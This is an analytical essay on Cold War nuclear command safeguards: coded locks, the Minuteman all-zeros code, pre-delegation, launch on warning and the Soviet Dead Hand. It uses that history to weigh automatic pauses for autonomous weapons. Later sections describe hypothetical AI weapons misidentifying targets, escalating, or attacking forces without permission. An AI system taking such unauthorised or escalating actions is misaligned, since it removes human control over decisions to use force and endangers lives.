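Weapons in Europe caused more concern because some were in the hands of allies. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured European storage sites with members of Congress. At one airbase he found German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs, with German pilots in virtual control of them. He asked the young American sentry what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. The sentry was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014)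 takes this story from the Sandia documentary *Always/Never*.

President Kennedy addressed the dilemma with locks. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160), committed the government on 6 June 1962 to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether they were with American or allied units. The lock, which became known as a permissive action link (PAL), keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

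Kennedy chose from a list of options, with dates and costs, that his science adviser had sent him eight days earlier (Wiesner (1962), in *Permissive Action Links*). Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, quotes a passage from the declassified papers in which the writer expected the locks to protect against "individual psychotics" and to deter troops from using weapons without permission when tension was high. The worry extended to senior officers, and Bellovin also quotes a general who served under Power at SAC and used to fear that his commander "was not stable".

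How a PAL works is mostly secret. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, pieced together a likely design from published papers. The detonators need a high-voltage supply, and the lock probably interrupts the path to it. The earliest devices were mechanical or electromechanical, and the newest contain a microprocessor. Separate codes arm different groups of weapons, disarm them, test the lock or change its key. A tamper-resistant skin surrounds the critical parts so a thief cannot simply wire around the lock.

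Recent codes have six or 12 digits, and too many wrong attempts permanently disable the weapon. The number of attempts allowed is not public, but a thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it. This feature also works against the "always" side of the dilemma, because a legitimate crew that keeps entering the wrong code will disable its own weapon.

The bigger problem for readiness was that the code had to reach the crew. American officials feared that communications in Europe were so fragile that an attack might destroy the weapons there before anyone could authorize their use. With a lock, they had one more message to deliver in time. Bellovin writes that military leaders strongly opposed PALs for this reason and because they resented the suggestion that the country could not trust its own forces. A post in *When your security is too secure*,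 a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, adds that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them.

The generals came to accept PALs when they saw that the locks would make it easier to spread nuclear weapons out. They could station small ones close to the front line without fearing that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

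Installation was slow, even though the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the programme top priority. Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, when the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American bombs. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks. Missile submarines got their own control system only by 1997.

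Other governments relied on people rather than locks. The United States had fitted locks to its own weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and in 1971 it offered the Soviets the technology. Soviet officials declined, preferring a system in which the military, the KGB and a political officer watched one another.

Britain also did without coded locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until the service retired the last of them in 1998. British missile submarines can fire without a code from London. When officials raised the idea of locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. Britain also had a practical reason to leave locks off its submarines, which may have to retaliate after an attack has killed everyone who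 could send them a code.

### Strong links and weak links

Codes do not protect a weapon from fire, lightning or a plane crash, any of which can send electricity through it. In the early 1970s Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, two Sandia scientists, studied this risk across the US stockpile. They showed officials circuit boards that had burned in nuclear weapons accidents. They worried most about bombers on constant runway alert, where heat from a fire could set off the battery that armed a weapon.

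The military reaction was hostile. According to a former Sandia scientist in the documentary, officers believed there was already "enough safety". Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official who had worked at Sandia, is said to have replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Burr notes that the documentary softens this, and that the briefing took years to affect the weapons in service.

Modern US weapons deal with the problem by combining strong links, switches that respond only to a unique pattern of pulses, with weak links. Bellovin describes a switch that requires a 24-bit pattern and locks up after a single wrong bit. A random 24-bit string would match about once in 16.8 million (2^24) attempts. Accidents do not always produce random signals, so designers also avoid patterns that regular electrical noise might produce.

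The weak link is a part the weapon needs to fire, such as a capacitor, that fails under less heat or stress than the strong link. Designers place the two close together so that an accident exposes both to the same conditions. In a fire, the capacitor fails first, and by the time the heat could force the strong-link switch closed, the weapon can no longer detonate.

This arrangement makes the weapon only slightly less reliable. The pattern is not secret, and equipment on the aircraft or missile generates it when the weapon is properly armed, so the crew doesn't need to receive it from the president and can't lose it. The weak link fails only in conditions that would probably have wrecked the weapon anyway. A switch can still jam, but a strong link only has to distinguish a deliberate signal from one produced by a burning wire, which is much easier than distinguishing a valid order from an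 invalid one, as a PAL must.

In the 1980s, safety experts wanted the less sensitive explosive in a new warhead for the Navy's Trident missile. The Navy overruled them because the explosive was heavier, which would have shortened the missile's range or reduced the number of warheads it could carry.

### The Minuteman panel and the eight zeros

NSAM-160 did not cover the Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the United States and could launch within seconds of an order. According to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials postponed a decision on locks for these missiles until they had studied a feasibility report. The underground launch centres eventually had a panel with eight small wheels for entering an "enable" code, without which the missiles would not respond to the crew's launch keys. People later disagreed publicly about what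 the code was and whether it restrained anybody.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a scholar of nuclear command at Princeton, said that the code was 00000000 until 1977. He said that all the crews knew it and that their checklist required them to check that the wheels were set to zero before they unlocked the missiles. The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. According to Blair, the document also showed a panel with a different setting and gave the impression that crews in the 1970s had always needed a code from outside.

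Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own papers. The 1973 technical manual shows the panel with every wheel at zero and gives 00000000 as the setting "under normal conditions". Its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. At step 5, a crew member just turns a switch to "enable". This is evidence against reading "under normal conditions" to mean that the zeros were a resting position that crews would change in a war. The March 1978 checklist does include a step for entering a code, numbered 16A, and gives a new resting position for the wheels.

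According to SAC's official history for 1977, a programme called Rivet Save removed the enable code from the launch centres, ending the centres' "independent launch capability", as the historians called it. A new panel would unlock the missiles only after the crew dialled in a code that arrived with the launch order.

This settles the more important question in Blair's favour. Before 1977 the crews already had whatever they needed to unlock their missiles, so the panel could not have stopped them from launching without permission. The manual and Blair's own experience are also strong evidence that the code was all zeros. The Air Force's denial may still be true in a narrow sense, because no crew has ever launched a Minuteman in war, with zeros or any other code.

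SAC's motive is less certain. Blair said elsewhere that SAC feared the codes would not be available in an emergency, which fits its record, but the passages he quotes from the manuals give the setting without the reason for it. Besides the panel, the launch rules required two officers to turn their keys together and the crew of a second launch centre to do the same. Blair thought these rules were weaker than they looked, and claimed that two officers could have composed a launch order that the entire missile force would have accepted as genuine.

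SAC fixed the panel so that it could save money by employing fewer launch officers, not because it had grown more worried about rogue crews. The remaining officers would have to serve more often, so SAC decided to let one of them sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the rule against leaving anyone alone with nuclear weapons or their controls, and a real code compensated for the lack of a second person watching. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and the Air Force had ignored it.

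### What commanders got in return

Feaver's paradox of control predicts that people will work around a safeguard that gets in the way of their job. The Minuteman panel is the clearest case here, if Blair is right about the motive. SAC's job was to launch within minutes of a valid order, and using a lock code that everyone knew removed the risk that a secret code would prevent a launch. The crews who napped broke a rule simply because their shifts were long and dull. Such violations continued after the Cold War. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most were not necessarily dangerous, but some were deliberate breaches of safety rules.

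A safeguard is especially easy to neutralize when its users control its setting. Setting the Minuteman lock's wheels to zero made it useless without any sabotage or forgery, and the lock still passed inspection because zero was the approved setting. The 1977 change worked better because it removed the code from the building.

Commanders accepted restraints more readily when these left their ability to respond intact, and even more so when they got something in return. Fail Safe allowed SAC to launch its bombers on a doubtful warning. PALs allowed the Army and Air Force to move weapons closer to the front. Rivet Save allowed SAC to cut its staff. The Navy turned down the less sensitive explosive, which offered only safety and would have meant less range or fewer warheads. The strong link is a partial exception, since it cost little but still met years of resistance, perhaps because adopting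 it meant admitting that existing weapons were less safe than officials had said.

These are a few cases from one country, and other explanations fit some of them. The generals' dislike of Kennedy may have mattered as much as their fear of a blocked order, and money may explain some of the delay. But the record gives little reason to think a military will keep a safeguard working merely because a president has ordered it. Kennedy had the authority to make the armed forces install locks when he signed NSAM-160, yet twelve years later some of the weapons he had named still had none.

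## Delegation and automatic retaliation that guarantee a nuclear response

Locks and recall procedures do not ensure a nuclear response if the president dies in the first minutes of a war. In May 1957, less than a year before SAC adopted its turn-back procedure for bombers, President Eisenhower signed an authorization that let a few senior officers use nuclear weapons without asking him. Later the United States prepared to launch missiles on warning of an attack alone, and the Soviet Union built a system that could pass on a launch order after an attack had killed its leaders. All three measures made a response more certain, but they weakened the "never" guarantee to different degrees.

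### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use force under stated conditions. Eisenhower first granted such authority in the mid-1950s, for the air defence of US territory. The 1957 authorization extended this to other emergencies "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president.

Officials took more than two years to turn this into instructions for commanders, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. He wanted to be sure that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). In June 1958 he told officials that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders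 to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In December he ruled out passing the authority further down without his approval, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

The commanders with this authority included the heads of SAC and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarized the rules in September 1964, when they were still essentially Eisenhower's.

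| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult the president |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire on the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Soviet attack on US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory | Make every effort to reach him first |
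| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Order a strike on Soviet territory (head of SAC) | Strike only if he could not be reached |

The instructions covered only large attacks, so that a skirmish would not set off a nuclear response. The authority lapsed once a commander could reach the president or a successor. But commanders had to consult only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command", so a general about to lose his headquarters would judge for himself whether there was time to call. The rules also made little distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. Burr points out that if Warsaw Pact troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

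A later plan, Project Furtherance, provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Feaver and Geers report that in October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these arrangements, but whether any survive is not public.

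Pre-delegation was easiest to justify for air defence. A defensive missile has only a few minutes to hit a bomber, and it explodes mostly over the defender's own side, so a mistaken shot is less likely to start a war than a bomb on Soviet soil. In the decision rule for acting on a warning, the harm from acting wrongly (W) is smaller than for an offensive strike, while the harm from letting a bomber through (F) is very large. Eisenhower called such use "a very much less serious matter". But some of the weapons would have exploded over Canada, and US war plans called for thousands of them, according to the National Security Archive (2010).

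### Why a delegated commander can forge an order

Pre-delegation is meant for when all links to the president are lost, so it cannot work if the weapons need a code that only the president can send. The commander must already have everything a valid order requires. A missile crew can check that his order has the right form, but not whether the president is dead. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with this authority must be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him, which left his integrity as the only protection against his misuse of it.

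An honest commander could also disagree with the president about when to strike. General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor at SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The instructions later sent to SAC are partly declassified in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The published parts refer to a situation in which a nuclear attack has "in fact occurred" and been authenticated, and the Joint Chiefs cannot be reached. They do not allow the first strike LeMay described.

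Feaver and Geers explain why presidents might still prefer pre-delegation to the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president, congressional leaders and the cabinet, few of whom would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and an attack could kill many of them at once. If command passed automatically down the military hierarchy instead, several people might believe they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. Pre-delegation keeps legal authority with the president and costs almost nothing, but it would be difficult to revoke during a fast-moving war.

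Secrecy reduced the arrangement's value as a deterrent, since an enemy who did not know the generals could retaliate might still think it worthwhile to kill the president. But publishing the details would help the enemy find ways to defeat it. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority and did not correct the record when Bundy advised him to make a statement.

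### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The US Joint Chiefs used "launch under attack" for the same thing, though other officials reserved that term for a launch after the first explosions.

Soviet land-based missiles took about half an hour to reach the United States. Radars deployed in the early 1960s could give 15 minutes' warning, and satellites later gave nearly 30. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas that estimated how much of this time a president would have. The study allowed four minutes to transmit and decode the order and 11 for launch crews to receive, check and carry it out. That left about 15 minutes for officers to assess the warning, contact the president and get a decision. Blair, the former launch officer, thought the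 crews needed three minutes at most. A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US military, estimated that the missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided, which would leave up to 23 minutes before the decision had to be made.

Missiles from submarines would arrive much sooner. In 1981 a Pentagon study considered an attack that hit US command posts and communications three and a half minutes after the first missile emerged from the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could complete a launch in that time. Launch on warning was therefore least dependable against the kind of attack most likely to kill the president before he could give an order.

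Supporters of launch on warning argued that Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, wrote in the early 1970s that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on US missiles "a relatively risky and unattractive" option. The RAND team wanted to develop the capability as a deterrent but not announce it, because critics would call it dangerous. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it might do. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) therefore distinguishes between having the option and having a policy of using it.

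Many insiders thought even having the option to launch under attack was a mistake. Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House national security staff objected in autumn 1979, when the option had just entered the war plan. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that US missiles were under attack. Even if the warning was right, he argued, US missiles would mostly hit silos that the Soviets had already emptied, and the explosions could destroy US warheads arriving in a later, larger strike. He wanted the option cancelled, but his memorandum probably got no further than Brzezinski.

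A few weeks later, the false alarm of 9 November 1979 partly supported Odom, although satellites helped show that it was false. The weakness he described had been known since at least 1969, when a White House analyst found that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The analyst also expected about one false alarm a year from the new satellites. At that rate, if surprise attacks happened once a century, about 100 of every 101 satellite alarms would be false.

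Other officials objected to the pressure on the president. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide within minutes but said that no policy should require such a quick decision. It also found that launching under attack would require a way to transfer authority very quickly if nobody could reach the president. Launching under attack was meant to avoid losing missiles, but it might therefore also have required more delegation.

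### Petrov and the Soviet procedure

Early on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launched from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and his crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely and did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also knew that the satellites, which had formally entered service only the previous December, gave false alarms. He told the next command centre that the warning was false. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the sensor's signal in difficult lighting.

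Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, praises Petrov's judgement but thinks he probably did not prevent a war. According to Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The alarm appears to have reached all of them automatically, so Petrov could not have stopped it and could only add his opinion that it was false.

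Soviet procedure also allowed leaders to wait. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the procedure from interviews, memoirs and other sources. In peacetime the missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. If the General Staff accepted an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could use portable terminals to send a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible but did not order one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still decide not to respond, for example if they thought a single missile had been fired by accident.

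Like SAC's turn-back procedure, the preliminary command let leaders respond to a doubtful warning with a reversible step. It weakened safety while it was in force because it removed the physical barriers to a launch and gave conditional authority to a reserve command post.

Some sources dispute that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* states that the Soviet command system was built on launch on warning. Soviet arms negotiators talked in 1970 about emptying their silos before enemy missiles arrived, and Ford reports that Soviet forces had practised this by 1988. Podvig agrees that the system technically allowed such a launch. But the Soviet Union had no forward radar sites like those that gave the United States more time, so waiting for its radars to confirm a satellite alarm would have left leaders almost no time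 to decide. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes since the 1960s, told Podvig that the launch order could come only after the first explosions.

Podvig's explanation is more convincing for 1983, because several skeptical officers would have had to accept a single satellite alarm, and retaliation would still have had to wait for explosions. He admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

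Operators' distrust of their equipment was a safeguard against false orders, but it could also block valid ones. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognized the order as a mistake. This was reassuring for the "never" side of the dilemma, but officers who had learned to doubt such orders might also have hesitated over a real one.

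### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

A government that waits for nuclear explosions before responding risks losing its leaders in them. The Soviet Union prepared for this with reserve command posts and a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Its rockets would fly high above the country and broadcast launch orders to missile silos, bypassing any command posts the attack had destroyed. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates Perimeter's start to 1985.

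The best-known account of how it worked is by Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a Wired article for which he interviewed former Soviet officials. Passages quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) and Macaulay ePortfolios' *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), together with Podvig's research, suggest this sequence:

1. In a crisis, senior leaders activate the system. Podvig thinks that the preliminary command does this.
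2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether communication with the General Staff still works.
4. If the line is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers order a launch, the command rockets send the order to the surviving missiles.

Sources disagree most about the fourth step. RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without real-time orders from national leaders. Horowitz says that in most accounts Perimeter passes authority to local commanders, and that people still dispute how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing Thompson's article, says that one man in a bunker makes the decision, while Beudot says that three duty officers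 do. Podvig does not know how much freedom the officers had, but concludes that the system never operated fully automatically.

Podvig's best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party department for military industry. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes his complaint that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would have activated in a crisis and notified the enemy about. Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter had already been such a system.

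Still, keeping people in the bunker may have added little judgement, because an officer who saw signs of nuclear explosions and could not reach Moscow would have had little other information. The system's conditions were also not independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could both set off the sensors and cut the line to the General Staff. The main safeguard was that Perimeter stayed off in normal times. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, a failure could lead to a nuclear launch.

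Two of Thompson's Soviet sources, the former colonel Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads" (quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing the country would retaliate even if he died. That would lower F, the harm from holding back, and so raise the certainty needed to justify an immediate launch.

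The argument is sound if the leader trusts the system and waits. Perimeter could calm a Soviet leader even if the enemy did not know about it, but it could deter a strike on Moscow only if the enemy did. Soviet leaders did not explain their command procedures to Washington. But the evidence that Perimeter was built to calm leaders comes from later interviews with Soviet insiders, and no Soviet leader is known to have held back in a crisis because of it.

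### When states give up central control

Arceneaux sorts nuclear command systems by when leaders give lower-level commanders the ability to use the weapons. A commander may be physically able to fire without having the legal authority.

Under delegative control, commanders have this ability even in peacetime because they hold assembled weapons, usually without coded locks. The force can respond quickly even if its leaders are dead, but accidents and unauthorized use are a constant risk. The United States came close to this arrangement in 1959 because Eisenhower's chosen commanders needed to already have the means to act when a crisis began.

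Under conditional control, leaders keep tight control of nuclear weapons in peacetime and release them early in a crisis, as armies mobilize. Crews then assemble weapons and remove locks, which a rival may see as preparation for an attack. Military commanders also gain influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders may want to compromise. Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in this group and warns that approaching Russia's red lines, even without crossing them, makes nuclear use more likely. He also says that Russia stores warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime, but this is questionable because, according to Podvig, Soviet crews began keeping armed missiles in their silos in the 1960s.

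Under assertive control, leaders delay the handover until late in a crisis, after heavy conventional fighting or even nuclear strikes. They often store warheads separately and rely on coded locks. Arceneaux considers this the safest arrangement in a crisis, because fewer people can fire the weapons and the state makes fewer threatening preparations. But an enemy's first strike may destroy the state's weapons, leaders or communications before it can respond. China, his example of assertive control, accepts this risk.

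### Secure retaliation and the need for speed

Soviet planners could tolerate delay because they expected to lose much of their force and still have enough left to retaliate. Podvig cites a document in which the military assumed that only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Khromov told him that riding out an attack was preferred partly because it gave leaders more time to decide.

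Ford would give American and Russian leaders more time in the same way. He would keep the ability to launch quickly but remove the reasons to use it, by making communications more likely to survive and improving missile defence. Many advocates of disarmament want to make a rapid launch physically impossible, for example by taking missiles off alert. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) instead urges the two presidents to give up launch on warning together and stop practising it.

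Governments with secure nuclear forces have not given up the option to launch on warning. The United States kept it even though its missile submarines could hide at sea, because officials thought uncertainty would add to deterrence. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles had been launched at the country, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep attackers guessing, since Russia's geography still leaves its leaders little time.

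A secure nuclear force allows leaders to forgo delegation and automatic retaliation. A state without one has to delegate authority or automate its response to retaliate quickly enough. Horowitz expects the same pattern with AI: the more confident nuclear states are that they can retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to automate in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. He acknowledges that there is still too little evidence to test this.

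## How the dilemma applies to an automatic pause

Nuclear planners could hardly relax either requirement of the always/never dilemma, because failing at either could mean losing the country. No drone or computer virus poses that threat by itself, so the dilemma may not apply to automated forces at all. Feaver and Geers argued in 2017 that cyber weapons do not pose it, at least in its nuclear form. They were asking whether US cyber commanders should have advance authority to strike, as Eisenhower gave generals for nuclear weapons, but most of their reasoning applies to any fast weapon that is not nuclear.

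They argue that even an extreme cyber attack would probably do less damage than a mid-sized nuclear war, so a country could survive a late response or none. The effects are often temporary, and victims can sometimes reverse them quickly. The United States prepared for a nuclear war that never came, but its networks are under attack almost all the time, and the public tolerates it. Cyber attacks are also harder to trace. A ballistic missile has "a return address", but a hacker can work through hijacked computers in several countries. Investigators spent years on Moonlight Maze, a theft of US technical research and war-planning material, and found "disturbingly few clues" to its origin.

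In the decision rule for acting on a warning, low stakes, reversible damage and constant attacks all reduce F, the harm from holding back. Uncertainty about the attacker makes a wrong response more likely. All four premises therefore favour "never" over "always". Feaver and Geers would allow advance authority for defence far more readily than for attack. But mistakes in either direction still do harm, so the dilemma remains in a weaker form, and how weak depends on the weapon and the target. The stakes can be high even in cyberspace. Press reports describe Nitro Zeus, for example, as a US plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid.

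### A warship's missile defences

Late on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the incident, drawing on the Navy's investigation. One missile destroyed a jet just after its crew ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

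According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the team in the cruiser's command centre mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. The data link between ships and jets had been down for three hours that evening, and observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The U.S. Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake firmly enough. It later spent $55 million correcting faults in the cruiser's Aegis combat system.

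Two of Feaver and Geers's premises do not hold on a ship, where the damage is permanent and a missed attack is not tolerable just because attacks are frequent. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but a single missile that got through could have killed many sailors. The stakes are enormous for the crew, even though they are small for the United States. Attribution also matters, but in a different way, because the crew has to know whether a target is hostile and can work out later who sent it.

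People had a chance to call a halt. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off. An automatic pause with the right trigger could have acted sooner. Two missiles are too few to trip a breaker that counts shots. A breaker that blocked fire at unidentified targets would have saved the jet, which the ship's screens showed as "unknown". But a Houthi cruise missile would not identify itself as friendly either, so the same breaker could have stopped the crew from shooting one down, and the Navy could have lost a ship.

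### Drones on a disputed border

A border patrol has more opportunities for error. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI weapon guarding a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back, or advise its operators to. Such a weapon can also fail in surroundings that differ from those it was trained on, even when a person would think the differences irrelevant. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might do worse in the tropics, and nobody might notice until it was in use. India has already demonstrated a border defence robot.

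At first the stakes are as low as Feaver and Geers assumed for cyber attacks, because governments can replace drones, but they can rise in small steps. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines border fleets of tens of millions of drones with "red lines" written into their software. One violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper line on the other side, and so on up to a global war. This thought experiment gives no reason to think such a war is likely, but it describes how individually minor responses can add up to something irreversible. A drone force has only the limits on escalation that its designers build in. Human soldiers, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, can slow escalation because they get tired, feel sympathy for civilians and sometimes refuse orders.

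*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers autonomous weapons that misidentify targets in proxy wars or attack a great power's forces without permission. It judges that such conflicts are "somewhat likely" to make war between great powers more probable, but does not resolve serious counterarguments. Great powers avoided fighting one another during the Cold War despite heavy pressure to escalate, and AI might also help leaders manage a crisis.

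The Cold War record depends on people having had time to back down, and automated forces could take that time away. A pause would restore some of it with little military disadvantage, because a few minutes without drone attacks along a border would rarely decide who held the territory. Of the three cases here, an automatic pause is easiest to defend in this one.

### Strikes that reach nuclear command systems

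Some states use the same command network for their nuclear and conventional forces. If an enemy bombs part of that network to win a conventional battle, the victim may think a nuclear attack is coming. Strategists call this mixing "entanglement" and disagree about how dangerous it is.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that giving weapons and command systems both nuclear and conventional roles is not very dangerous. They also quote the other side. James Acton has warned that threats to use nuclear weapons after an attack on such systems could start an escalation cycle, and Caitlin Talmadge thinks that leaders might come to see limited nuclear use as their "least bad option". Kroenig and Massa reply that these warnings assume a state must "use or lose" its weapons, which they call a false dilemma because leaders nearly always have other choices.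 They add that nuclear powers used or threatened systems with both roles in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and that no leader chose nuclear escalation.

Recent work on military AI gives some reason to doubt that this record will hold. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (December 2025), autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and shooting at it from minutes to seconds. Software with incomplete data may also misread an adversary and recommend a premature or excessive response. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the intermediate steps at which leaders would normally stop and think.

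In the historical cases, people chose the targets and could consider how the enemy would react. Software that ranked targets by their value in the current battle would probably put a busy command post near the top, even if the post also controlled nuclear forces. The enemy would not know that the threat to its nuclear forces was unintended. Kroenig and Massa's point about incentives still applies, since a leader gains very little by starting a nuclear war, even after such a strike. The probability of disaster may therefore be low, but the disaster would be a nuclear war, and Feaver and Geers's main reason for setting the dilemma aside does not apply.

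A narrow pause would suit this case. Designers could bar automated systems from attacking listed sites, such as nuclear command posts, until a person approved the strike. The delay would matter little if the site was a fixed bunker, because it would still be there an hour later. But the list would be incomplete because states hide their nuclear command posts.

### False trips and missed trips

An automatic pause has its own always/never problem. It must always stop a runaway exchange, in which automated systems escalate by mistake, but never stop a response to a real attack. If it fails to trigger, the mistaken escalation continues, and if it triggers wrongly, it halts a force that should be fighting back.

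A sudden burst of engagements could be a sign of either a runaway or an attack. The escalation metric that Brown, Gould and Hamilton proposed would rise steeply in either case, since it measures how many forces are fighting, where and with what. If surges of a certain size were equally common in runaways and attacks, a commander who saw one would learn nothing about which was under way. A breaker is useful only if it is more likely to trip in a runaway than in an attack.

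Suppose a force experiences 200 surges, of which 180 are runaways and 20 are attacks. Its owner can choose between two settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tripping in a runaway | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of tripping in an attack | 20% | 5% |
| Runaways stopped | 171 | 126 |
| Runaways missed (missed trips) | 9 | 54 |
| Attacks met by a paused force (false trips) | 4 | 1 |

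The choice between the two settings should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The share of trips that are correct is a poor guide because it is high for both settings. It is 98% for the sensitive one, or 171 of 175. Moving from the cautious setting to the sensitive one stops 45 more runaways but leaves the force paused in three more attacks. The sensitive setting is therefore better if a false trip does less than 15 times as much harm as a missed runaway. Between 15 and 126 times, the cautious setting is better. Above 126 times, the force should have no breaker, because even the cautious setting's one false trip would do more harm than the 126 runaways it stops would have done.

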